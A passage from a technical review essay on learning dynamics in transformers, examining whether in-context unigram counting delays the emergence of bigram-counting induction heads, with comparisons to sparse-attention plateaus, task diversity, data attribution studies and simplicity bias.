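Replacing the unigram-optimal sequences with random ones removes the 0.066 gain from counting unigrams but leaves the further gain from counting bigrams unchanged. The number of updates and the share of useful sequences in each batch also stay the same. Bigram counting is still at a slight disadvantage on the extra sequences, because a network that counts bigrams in random tokens bases its predictions on chance fluctuations.

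If the random-token group learned as fast as the purely doubly stochastic group, the unigram signal would be the likely cause of the delay. If it learned as slowly as the original mixture group, dilution would be enough to explain the delay. A speed in between would show how much each contributes. Edelman and colleagues report no such run, although each of their training runs took less than ten minutes.

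Until someone runs this control, the mixture experiment supports the unigram explanation but doesn't rule out dilution. A delay of much more than a third would be hard to explain by dilution alone.

### Sparse attention takes time to find

A statistical induction head needs its first layer to put nearly all its attention on one position out of as many as a hundred, a pattern called sparse attention. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues argue in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) that learning sparse attention tends to produce a plateau followed by a sudden improvement, whatever the task.

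Their simplest task has no useful partial solution. Each sequence contains T random vectors of d numbers, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model has one attention score per position and a matrix of output weights. With uniform attention, its prediction can depend only on the average of the vectors. For T = 512, the best prediction from this average explains just 1/512 of the variation in the target.

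At the start, the attention scores get no gradient because the output weights are zero, and the output weights get only a weak gradient because the relevant vector has 1/T of the attention. In the approximate solution near the start, the output weights reach sinh(x) and the attention score of the relevant position reaches cosh(x) − 1, where x is the training time divided by T√d. At x = 0.1 these are 0.100 and 0.005, so the output weights are twenty times as large. At x = 1 they are 1.18 and 0.54, and each now speeds up the other's growth.

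The plateau therefore lengthens roughly in proportion to T√d. If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, the plateau shortens by a factor of about B, because uniform attention already gives the vector B times as much weight.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained real transformers, including on a recall task that an induction head can solve. Each sequence listed key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the network had to output the matching value. The table shows the effect of doubling one quantity, calculated from their fitted scaling laws. It also includes the quadratic law that Muşat and colleagues proved for their simplified transformer.

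| Setting | Doubling the context | Doubling the dimension or vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest model, Zucchet and colleagues | 2.0 times as long | 1.4 times as long |
| Transformer, linear task, Zucchet and colleagues | 1.7 times as long | 2.4 times as long |
| Transformer, recall task, Zucchet and colleagues | 4.8 times as long | 1.7 times as long |
| Simplified transformer, Muşat and colleagues | 4 times as long | not part of the result |

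The results for the two recall tasks agree fairly well, although one comes from fitting experiments and the other from a proof. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that context length matters so much in their task because the network must learn two sparse attention patterns together, and each adds to the exponent. Both patterns appeared in a single transition in their experiments.

The Markov chain task is easier for the second layer. On a three-token doubly stochastic chain, about a third of positions hold the current token, so the second layer starts with about a third of its attention on useful positions. Only the first layer has to learn to attend to one position among many. If the reasoning about exponents is right, the delay on Markov chains should grow roughly linearly with context length instead of quadratically. Nobody seems to have measured this.

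Sparse attention explains well the plateau that remains on doubly stochastic chains, where the unigram solution is no better than a uniform guess. It also fits the plateau before the final drop on eight-token chains, where unigram counting helped very little.

But removing the unigram signal does not make the sparse attention pattern easier to find. The context length, the alphabet and the position that the first layer must find all stay the same. If anything, the second layer's task becomes slightly harder. The current token fills about 61% of positions on average in two-token chains from the original distribution, because common tokens are also more likely to be the current one, but only 50% in doubly stochastic chains. Given the results on repetition, learning should then be slightly slower without the unigram signal, but Edelman and colleagues found that it was faster.

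The sparse-attention account therefore explains a baseline wait, and the unigram signal may lengthen it. Training networks on both kinds of chain at several context lengths, with matched λ, could test this. The wait on doubly stochastic chains would measure the baseline, and the difference in wait between the two kinds of chain would measure the effect of the unigram signal.

### Why extra tasks help in some mixtures

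Adding unigram-optimal sequences slowed learning, but adding other kinds of data can make it much faster. *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of inputs and outputs from an unknown function. The network had to infer the function from the earlier examples and predict the output for the next input.

In linear regression, for example, the output was a weighted sum of ten input numbers, with new weights for every sequence. In sparse parity, the inputs were ten numbers, each 1 or −1, and the output was the product of two or three of them, which the network had to identify.

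Every batch contained 64 sequences regardless of the number of tasks, so with six tasks, each task received about a sixth of the batch. For each task, the table gives the average number of updates before the network left its plateau on that task, over all combinations of the six tasks that included it. Kim and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

| Number of tasks trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Sparse parity on two inputs |
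|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | more than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

The effect is even larger if we count only the sequences from one task, as the mixture experiment does. Learning linear regression alone took about 2.3 million sequences, but learning it alongside five other tasks took only about 20,000 linear regression sequences. Dilution evidently does little harm when the model learns something useful from the rest of the batch.

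These networks also used a simple solution during their plateaus. They recognised which type of task a sequence came from, but then gave the best answer that ignores the specific examples. For linear regression, this meant using the average weights over all possible functions. The extra tasks still shortened the plateau despite this partial solution.

Kim and colleagues propose that the tasks share some hard-to-learn component, and that training on several tasks gives the network more ways to learn it. To test this, they trained a network on one task until it left its plateau, then switched it to another. The second plateau was usually much shorter than when training from scratch. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model, in which networks first learn the structure the tasks share and then learn the distinct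 parts of each task much faster.

This suggests why unigram-optimal chains do not help. The hard parts of the bigram solution are copying the previous token and matching it with the current one, and a network can predict unigram-optimal sequences without doing either. The network learns only unigram counting from these sequences, and it would learn that quickly anyway.

If the shared-component idea is right, other additions to the training data should help too, such as sequences that repeat a random string of tokens, because predicting the second copy requires a network to find earlier matches. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed such sequences into ordinary text while training language models with 0.13 to 1 billion weights. At the same total compute, this increased the activity of induction heads but did not reliably improve the models' ability to learn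 from examples in the prompt. They compared finished models and didn't measure plateau length, so the prediction remains open for Markov chains.

The benefits of diversity may not carry over to this task. Kim and colleagues found one exception to their pattern, a task called Regbench whose sequences come from randomly generated automata (simple machines that move between a few states). Training on quadratic regression at the same time did not shorten the plateau for Regbench, although training on Regbench did shorten the plateau for quadratic regression. Regbench is probably the closest of their tasks to in-context Markov chains.

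They also trained networks on a retrieval task that an induction head solves before switching them to the other tasks, but this did not significantly shorten the later plateaus. The regression and parity tasks therefore share more than the circuit that the bigram task requires.

Less variety can also speed up learning. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant vector with the same special vector in a fraction p of their sequences. In their simplest model, the formula for the length of the plateau implies that p = 0.5 makes the plateau about four times shorter when d = 64, even when the loss is measured without repetition. The repeated vector gave the output weights a stronger signal in one direction, which drew attention to the right position sooner.

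This raises the possibility that transformers learn doubly stochastic chains faster because these are a narrower family than ordinary chains. But the repetition effect came from reusing an identical vector, while Edelman and colleagues drew a new chain for every sequence, so the comparison is loose. To test this directly, researchers could compare two equally narrow families, one with uniform token frequencies and one in which every chain spends 5/6 of its time at one token. If narrowness were responsible, models should learn both quickly.

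### Do networks trade accuracy against complexity?

According to the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, networks learn unigrams first because a more complex predictor is worth using only when there is enough data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar trade-off to transformers. It models training as a gradual shift between strategies that depends on how well each predicts the data and how complex it is. It compares memorising the training tasks with generalising to new ones, so it bears only indirectly on unigrams and bigrams.

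The trade-off also gives a rough prediction about timing. Every batch contains new sequences, so the amount of data grows with training time. The network should switch to bigrams when the total reduction in log loss exceeds the extra description length of the more complex predictor.

On two-token chains, this predicts that the switch happens more than twice as early for uniformly drawn doubly stochastic chains as for the original distribution, because bigrams lower the loss by 0.19 per token instead of 0.08. The experimental result is in the same direction.

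It does not explain the mixture experiment, for the same reason the escape time does not. The average benefit from bigrams falls by a quarter, but the horizontal axis already accounts for the extra sequences this requires, so the two curves should drop at about the same point. Bigram counting makes slightly worse predictions on unigram-optimal sequences, but that changes this by only a few per cent.

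The length of the delay is an even bigger problem. Going by the dimensions in the paper, Edelman and colleagues' network has roughly 5,000 weights. Storing them all at 32 bits each takes 160,000 bits, or about 111,000 nats (the unit of the loss). On three-token chains from the original distribution, bigram counting lowers the loss by more than 0.1 nats per token, which is more than 10 nats per sequence of 100 tokens. Within about 11,000 sequences, the total reduction would therefore exceed the information needed to describe the entire network, but the second drop in the loss began only after about 92,000 sequences.

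A network that chose the best trade-off would have switched at least eight times sooner. We could make the theory fit by assuming the network uses only a small fraction of the information in each sequence, but we would then need to explain why it learns so inefficiently. One possible reason is that gradients vanish near partial solutions, which would make the delay an effect of how the network trains rather than of which predictor the data favour.

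## Does the same delay occur when language models are pretrained?

Language models also form induction heads fairly abruptly, but they train on ordinary text with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). In such text, "unigram statistics" can mean how often each token appears in the current context or how often it appears across the whole training corpus. The Markov chain experiments concern only the first.

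### Corpus frequencies and context frequencies

A token has one frequency across the training corpus and another within the passage that the model is reading. Suppose "otter" makes up one word in 100,000 of a corpus but four of the first 200 words of an article about otters. The corpus frequency doesn't depend on the passage, so a model can store it in its weights and use it without attention. The model must get the frequency in the article from the context. After those 200 words, a model that counts tokens in context gives "otter" a probability of about 0.02, which is 2,000 times its corpus frequency.

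Bigrams divide in the same way. A model can store the fact that "otter" often follows "sea". But if the article keeps mentioning an otter called Milo, the model can learn only from the context that "Milo" often follows "otter". Induction heads pick up this second kind of bigram.

Edelman and colleagues' networks saw a new Markov chain in every sequence, so they had no useful frequencies to store, and the result applies only to frequencies in the context. A language model can store frequencies from its whole training corpus, and a stored bigram table already predicts much better than a uniform guess. The in-context unigram solution therefore helps only as much as it improves on these stored statistics.

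### Which n-grams come first

Researchers studying the order in which language models learn n-grams have mostly looked at corpus frequencies. Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found evidence that language models match the low-order n-gram statistics of their training data before the higher-order ones. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared a model's predictions with rules based on n-gram counts from the training data and found that the model progressed from simple rules to more complex ones. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) later reported that such phases are consistent across architectures, training data and model sizes.

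Two earlier studies cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that induction heads emerge only after models have learned bigrams. Edelman and colleagues' networks also learned a simpler solution first in the Markov chain task, but both that solution and the later one used in-context statistics. The bigrams that language models learn first are corpus statistics stored in the weights.

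To show the same delay in a language model, we would need to find a period when its predictions followed the token counts of the current passage, and then show that this period delayed the formation of induction heads. The studies below measure when or whether induction heads form, but do not compare the models' predictions with these counts.

### A law for when induction heads emerge

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (sequences per update) and the context size C (tokens per sequence). They also analysed six public models from the Pythia family, with up to 7 billion parameters. To detect induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measured each head's attention from tokens in the second copy to the tokens that followed their matches in the first. They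 defined emergence as the point where this score began to rise steeply.

The number of updates before emergence was approximately

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

For batches of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across 35 models. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. Model size made no significant difference.

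Whether a change makes induction heads emerge earlier depends on whether training is measured in updates or tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%. On the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues, however, longer contexts lengthened the plateau. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer contexts make the right token harder to find but also supply more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, and that in ordinary text these benefits outweigh the added difficulty.

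The law has no term for unigram statistics, and we can't derive one from the experiments behind it. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens in the web text, the share of tokens that had already occurred in the same sequence rose from 17% to 46%. The chance that such a token was followed by the same token as before rose from 7% to 14%. Longer contexts therefore increase the reward for both counting tokens and matching pairs, so we can't separate the two effects.

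In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context sizes fixed and changed only the proportion of text chunks that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the induction score rise more steeply, but the emergence point did not change significantly. With too little repetition, induction heads did not form.

At a context of 1,024 tokens, larger batches made induction heads emerge after fewer updates, but the final validation loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and got worse beyond that.

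### Repeated tokens and repeated pairs

Aoyama and colleagues next generated artificial text in which they could control repetition. They took a table of bigram frequencies from web text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and sampled sequences of 64 tokens from it. The first half of each sequence contained no repeated tokens. In the second half, they set two quantities:

- frequency, the share of tokens that had already occurred in the sequence
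- reliability, the share of those repeated tokens that were followed by the same token as before

Frequency is closely related to the in-context unigram signal, since counting tokens pays off when tokens recur. Reliability determines how useful an induction head is. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models, each with two layers and 50 million parameters, on different combinations of the two. Induction heads formed when reliability exceeded roughly

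0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

This threshold is 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9, 0.37 at 0.1 and 0.89 at 0.01. A higher frequency therefore made induction heads easier to form, although it also made token counting more useful. We can't tell from this whether token counting does any harm, because each additional repeated token also gave the model another chance to learn matching.

Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped. With the values swapped, nine in ten tokens were repeats, but matching the previous occurrence gave the right answer only one time in ten. The simplest explanation is that an induction head is usually wrong on such text, so forming one would help the network little. This comparison looks closer to the stumbling-block idea because a network could also do well on that text by predicting the tokens it had already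 seen.

Aoyama and colleagues treat the two settings as having the same number of repeated pairs, but their sampling procedure seems to make the numbers differ. A copied token is itself a repeat, so at high reliability one copy tends to lead to another. By a rough calculation, a nominal frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 produce repeats at over 40% of positions in the second half, and more than four times as many repeated pairs as the swapped setting.

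The threshold also does not carry over to real text. Web text in sequences of 64 tokens has a frequency of 0.17, and at that frequency the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30. The average reliability is only 0.07, yet induction heads still form. The averages may hide large differences in how repetitive passages are.

### Does an uneven token distribution matter?

In the experiments closest to Edelman and colleagues' question, Aoyama and colleagues varied the overall distribution of tokens. They constructed transition matrices for 10,000 tokens with three properties:

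- marginal shape, meaning the long-run frequencies of the tokens, which were uniform, Gaussian (a bell curve) or Zipfian (inversely proportional to a token's rank, as in natural language)
- local dependency, meaning that the next token depends on the current one
- categoriality, meaning that tokens fall into groups with similar successors, as colour words do

These properties have 12 combinations, but only nine are possible. Without local dependency, all rows of the matrix are identical, as in a unigram-optimal chain, so tokens cannot fall into distinct groups.

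Each data set used one fixed matrix throughout training, so a model could store the corpus's marginal shape in its weights. We can calculate the corpus-level unigram signal from the entropies in the paper, using the formula ln k − H(π) from the first section. The table also shows when induction heads formed in the data sets with local dependency, at three settings of frequency and reliability.

| Marginal shape | Corpus-level unigram signal | Share of the possible gain | Heads at 0.1 and 0.1 | Heads at 0.1 and 0.3 | Heads at 0.9 and 0.9 |
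|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 0 | about 0% | no | no | yes |
| Gaussian | 0.65 | 13% | no | no | yes |
| Zipfian | 2.61 | 53% | no | only with categories | yes |

The shape of the marginal distribution mattered only near the boundary between forming and not forming induction heads, where just the Zipfian data set with both local dependency and categories produced them. With plenty of repetition, shape made no difference, and with very little, induction heads didn't form whatever the shape. So the strongest corpus-level unigram signal accompanied the formation of induction heads, whereas Edelman and colleagues found that the in-context unigram signal slowed it.

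The two findings don't conflict. Aoyama and colleagues' models could learn the Zipfian frequencies once and keep them, so they didn't have to use attention to count tokens. The experiments also tested whether induction heads had formed by the end of training, not when they formed. Aoyama and colleagues say they didn't study timing in these data sets because the smaller vocabulary would probably change it. The evidence for the Zipfian advantage also comes from a single combination of properties, and the repeat runs they describe with other random seeds cover only natural text.

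No data set without local dependency produced induction heads according to the attention measure, but other measures showed copying in some of the models trained with the highest repetition. Copying was useful because the sampling procedure still inserted repeated pairs, even though the matrix made successive tokens independent. Aoyama and colleagues could not explain why these models copied without the usual attention pattern.

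### Changing the weight of training examples

Other researchers have made induction heads form earlier or later by changing the training data while a language model learns, but each intervention also affects how much copying repeated pairs lowers the loss.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a model with 3 million parameters on 13 million text sequences. For 500 steps at a time, they quadrupled the loss on tokens that completed a repeated pair, which are the tokens an induction head predicts. All runs started with the same weights and used the same data in the same order.

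In the ordinary run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. When Lee and colleagues increased the weight of these tokens between steps 4,000 and 4,500 or between steps 5,000 and 5,500, the heads formed sooner, as early as about step 5,000. Increasing the weight between steps 2,000 and 2,500 had little effect on the timing. Increasing it in earlier windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming.

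Lee and colleagues could roughly predict these effects from the ordinary run. At each stage, they sampled many small changes to the weights and measured whether the losses on different induction tokens rose and fell together. Extra weight helped when this relationship was strengthening rapidly and hurt when it was still weak.

Extra weight early in training on tokens that complete a repeated pair might delay pair matching by reinforcing in-context unigram counting. Each of these tokens has also appeared earlier in the passage, so a model that cannot yet match pairs can still lower its loss on them by raising the probability of every token that has already appeared. This explanation would fit Edelman and colleagues' view that the unigram solution slows the learning of in-context bigrams. But Lee and colleagues did not measure unigram counting, and the sudden change in the loss might have disrupted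 training in some other way.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, patterning, by Wang and Murfet (2026). Patterning estimates how small changes in the data would affect a model's internal structure, then uses these estimates to choose which tokens to emphasise. In a model with 3 million parameters, reweighting tokens this way could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads.

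### Removing and adding training samples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, worked with larger models, from 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample affects a model, and restricted the calculation to the weights of a single attention head. They then retrained the models through the period when induction heads form, either ignoring or repeating the most influential samples, which made up at most 10% of the data.

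Removing these samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. In the end, all the models reached similar induction scores, so the samples mainly affected how fast the heads formed. Heads continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples.

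The influential samples tended to be very repetitive text, such as XML files, LaTeX, database rows and meaningless repeated strings. Chen and colleagues used a language model to write programs that generate similar text, and added it to the training data during the same period. The table shows the induction scores at the end of that period.

| Model size | Ordinary training | With synthetic text | Change |
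|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |

These are differences in score at a fixed point, so they do not say how many steps the synthetic text saved.

Repetitive text also has a very strong in-context unigram signal. Suppose a string cycles through four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A uniform guess has a loss of 10.8, and counting tokens in context reduces this to 1.4, which is 87% of the possible gain. Yet Chen and colleagues found such text to be among the best for learning induction, which suggests that a strong in-context unigram signal is not always an obstacle. Unlike in the unigram-optimal sequences in Edelman and colleagues' mixture, a model can lower its loss further on these strings by matching pairs. This strong bigram signal may outweigh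 any interference.

### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues removed the bigram signal instead of strengthening it. They trained models with 1 billion parameters and left out the loss on every token that, with the token before it, repeated a pair from earlier in the context (31.7% of tokens). They kept the loss on tokens that recurred after a different token, so counting tokens in context could still help.

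After 5,000 steps, the model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a model with ordinary training. A control model that ignored the same number of positions, chosen at random, scored 93.5%. By the end of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 attention heads had scored above 0.8 on the induction measure at some point, compared with one head in the first model.

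This intervention removed the reward for copying and also penalized it. At the remaining positions, the next token was never one that had followed the current token earlier in the passage, so copying an earlier successor was always wrong. Consistent with this, six of the model's ten strongest pair-matching heads lowered the probability of the correct repeated token.

Sabry and Belz came closer to separating unigrams from bigrams in their experiments with repeated random strings, because they reversed the second copy in some of the strings. Forward and reversed copies contain each token equally often, so in-context unigram counts are equally informative for both, but only forward copies repeat the pairs that an induction head needs. Sabry and Belz compared only finished models. Comparing when heads formed on the two kinds of string would have shown the effect of adding bigram signal while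 holding the unigram signal constant.

### Why the delay is hard to test in text

None of these experiments removed the in-context unigram signal from text and measured how long induction heads then took to form. They therefore leave untested whether the delay that Edelman and colleagues found also occurs in language models.

Their own method of training on sequences where token counts are useless would be difficult to apply to text. A passage of 1,000 tokens uses only a small part of a vocabulary of 50,000, so a token that has already appeared is more likely to appear again. Researchers cannot remove this signal by filtering out repeated tokens, because that would also remove the repeated pairs that induction heads need to learn from.

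## When does a simple solution block a better one, and when does it help?

Networks learn a simple solution first on many tasks besides in-context Markov chains. The simple solution can delay the better one, or prevent the network from ever learning it, however long training continues. It can also speed up learning by supplying a part that the better solution needs.

The two-layer transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained on Markov chains eventually learned to count bigrams with every random seed, so the bigram solution was only delayed. It is uncertain how much of the delay unigram counting caused.

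### Simple terms that expose harder ones

The clearest examples of a simple solution helping come from functions of random inputs that are each 1 or −1. Suppose there are 100 inputs and the label is the product x1x2x3. No single input or pair of inputs helps predict the label, because the rest of the product is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A learner that tested combinations would have to find the right triple among 161,700.

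Now suppose the label is x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. The input x1 alone is correlated with this label, so the learner can find it by testing the 100 inputs one at a time. It can then find x1x2 by testing the product of x1 with each of the other 99 inputs, and x1x2x3 by testing the product of x1x2 with each of the remaining 98. Although this label has more terms, the learner needs at most 297 tests, because each term it finds narrows the search for the next.

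Networks trained by gradient descent benefit in a similar way. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same five-layer network on two targets with 30 inputs. One was the product of ten particular inputs. The other, a "staircase", was the sum x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 and so on, up to that same product. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, shorter terms first, but made no progress on the product alone.

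Learning a simple term first can increase the gradient for a more complex one. With 100 inputs, the gradient's correlation with each relevant input at the start of training is about 1/100 if the target is x1x2x3. If the target also contains x1 and x1x2 as separate terms, the correlation with x1 is of order 1. Once some neurons respond to x1, a small weight on x2 makes their output depend on x1x2, because neurons are non-linear. The target contains that product, so the gradient for x2 is now large.

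*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) turned this into a general measure called the leap. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term of the target adds when the terms are ordered to add new inputs as gradually as possible. With d inputs, a target with leap k takes about d^(k−1) training steps, or about d steps if k is 1.

| Target | Leap | Approximate steps with 100 inputs |
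|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1 | 100 |
| x1x2x3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| x1x2x3x4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| x1x2 + x1x2x3x4 | 2 | 100 |

The step counts ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Adding the term x1x2 to the product of four inputs makes the target ten thousand times faster to learn.

The general formula is a conjecture. Abbe and his co-authors proved it for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on a class of functions with normally distributed inputs. Their theorem does not cover attention.

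Staircase targets also produce plateaus. In one simulation, the target had four terms, with 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, and the error fell in four sudden drops separated by plateaus. The network stayed at a partial solution during each plateau, but learning the last term would have taken far longer without the earlier ones.

### Do unigram counts expose bigrams?

Unigram counting trains the output layer that the bigram solution needs, but it does not train copying or matching. In the staircase, by contrast, the next term also uses the weights on x1.

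For a closer comparison, we can repeat the minimal model's gradient analysis for a network that already predicts the unigram frequencies. This gives the following averages for two-token chains from the original distribution.

| Push | Network guesses uniformly | Network predicts unigram frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Layer two, towards matching (per token of context) | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| Layer one, towards the previous token (per unit of matching already learned) | 0.034 | 0.031 |

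Learning x1 in the staircase function makes the gradient for x2 much larger. In this model, by contrast, learning unigram counts shrinks the gradient for layer two by almost 90% and leaves layer one's about the same. So the unigram signal helps the network learn the bigram solution only until it has learned the unigram counts.

These figures come from the long-context approximation. With 100 tokens, the terms it omits may be as large as the 0.004 that remains, so the real drop is probably smaller. The calculation also does not explain why learning is faster on doubly stochastic chains.

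### Simple features that leave nothing to gain

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) is the best-known early evidence that simplicity bias can do harm. Its data sets contained several features of differing complexity, and a classifier could use any one of them by itself. In one data set, every image joined a simple handwritten digit to a more complex photograph. In the artificial data sets, a feature's complexity was the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary using it needs.

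The experiments tested which features a trained network used by scrambling some features across the test examples and leaving the others intact. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). On the artificial data sets, scrambling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the others left it at 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, even when more complex features were added to the data.

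The likely reason is that the simplest feature already classified the training examples, which left almost no loss for the other features to reduce. On Markov chains, unigram counting leaves a good part of the loss to reduce, and the gradient eventually leads the network to the better solution.

Later work refined and extended the 2020 result. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defined simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and showed that they have it. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) showed that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups of examples are more complex for the model than others.

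### A heuristic for connected graphs

A network can also settle on a simple solution that fails outside the training data, even though it could represent one that works there too. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, gave transformers a table showing which nodes of a graph are joined by an edge. The transformers had to predict, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them.

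An exact algorithm starts with each node's neighbours and repeatedly combines what the nodes can reach. One attention layer can triple the distance covered, so L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L edges. Ye and colleagues proved that this limit is exact for a simplified transformer with non-negative weights, and found the same limit in experiments with a standard two-layer transformer.

One heuristic is to predict that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. This often works on random graphs. It fails on a graph made of two separate groups of ten nodes, where every node is joined to all the others in its group, because every node has nine neighbours but no path links the groups.

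Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. On new graphs of the same kind, it got almost every graph entirely right. It got almost none right when the graphs were two separate chains of ten nodes or two fully connected groups of ten, even though the longest path in a ten-node chain has nine edges, which is within the limit for two layers. More layers and an extensive search over training settings did not help.

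They attribute this to the training graphs. Some random graphs contain connected pairs more than nine edges apart. The algorithm cannot reach these pairs, so training can reduce the loss on them only by strengthening the heuristic. Graphs with unconnected parts weaken the heuristic, because it wrongly predicts connections between those parts and the loss penalises it.

In a simplified one-layer model, Ye and colleagues separated the weights into an algorithmic part and a heuristic part. Both grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the algorithmic part grew while the heuristic part shrank, but the weights were still a mixture of the two when training ended.

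They then removed every training graph with a connected pair too far apart for the model. In the one-layer model, the algorithmic part rose to nearly 100% of the weights. The standard two-layer transformer, trained on graphs whose paths had at most nine edges, now generalised to the separate chains and also did better on the fully connected groups. Leaving in a small share of out-of-reach graphs did no harm, but removing too many graphs hurt generalisation. A one-layer model with a limit of three edges failed to generalise to longer chains if it had trained only on distances of up to two.

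The Markov chain task has no examples of this kind. A two-layer network can count bigrams on every training chain, so it never has to fall back on unigram counting. This may be one reason unigram counting delays the bigram solution but doesn't replace it.

### Noisy parities

In the connectivity task, the heuristic was worse than the algorithm on most of the training data. When the inputs are noisy, the simpler solution can be the best one for the training data.

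Suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, but each bit flips with probability 0.25 before the network sees it. If the network sees three 1s, the chance that all three were originally 1 is 0.75³, or about 0.42, so 0 is still the better guess. The true rule would make no errors on clean bits, but on the noisy bits it is wrong 14.5% of the time, while always answering 0 is wrong 12.5% of the time.

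A common measure of simplicity for such functions is sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped. The always-0 answer has a sensitivity of 0, and the rule above has 0.75. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) had already found that transformers tend to learn functions of lower sensitivity than LSTMs do. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The paper's experiments used noisy labels.

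*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) put the noise in the inputs and measured whether the networks had learned the true rule. The results were good for parity (whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd) and for majority votes among an odd number of bits. For both, the true rule is also the best way to predict from noisy bits. On several majority tasks with modest noise, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs.

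When random rules depended on five to eight bits, the transformers usually predicted noisy data nearly as well as possible without learning the true rule. This alone is weak evidence of simplicity bias, because a network with no such bias would also tend to learn the predictor with the lower loss.

Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a "trap", a rule for which a much less sensitive function predicts the noisy data about equally well. The transformers converged on the simpler function. The LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, but they memorised the training data instead. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity led transformers to learn the true rule, though only for a narrow range of strengths of that term. The added term did not work on a majority vote among four bits with heavy noise, where the simpler function predicted much better than the true rule.

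So in the trap, simplicity bias decides between two functions that the training loss hardly distinguishes. On Markov chains, the loss clearly favours bigrams.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested transformers and plain feed-forward networks on data with several competing features. Each feature was the parity of a hidden half of the bits in some group. Longer groups made a feature harder to learn, and random errors made it less reliable. In one experiment, five easy features each agreed with the label 60% of the time, while one harder feature always did. If the easy features' errors are independent, a network that takes a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time.

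With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network failed to use the reliable feature once its group had 10 or more bits. When the easy features had only two bits each, the failures began at 14 bits instead. The easiest features therefore did the least harm, which is the opposite of what we would expect if easy solutions blocked harder ones. But longer easy features also add irrelevant bits and make the data easier to memorise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ease.

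Competition is probably only part of the reason for these failures. Paren also trained transformers on a single parity with no rival feature. With a tenth as many updates and fresh examples in every batch, they could not learn groups of 12 or more bits. In another experiment, an eight-bit feature that was right 85% of the time competed with a second feature of up to 12 bits. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the more reliable feature.

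### An attention pattern that both helps and competes

The same simple solution can help with one ability and hinder others. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studied models like BERT, which learn by filling in masked words. Early in training, during a steep fall in the loss, some of their attention heads abruptly begin to link grammatically related words. The models' grammatical abilities appear soon afterwards.

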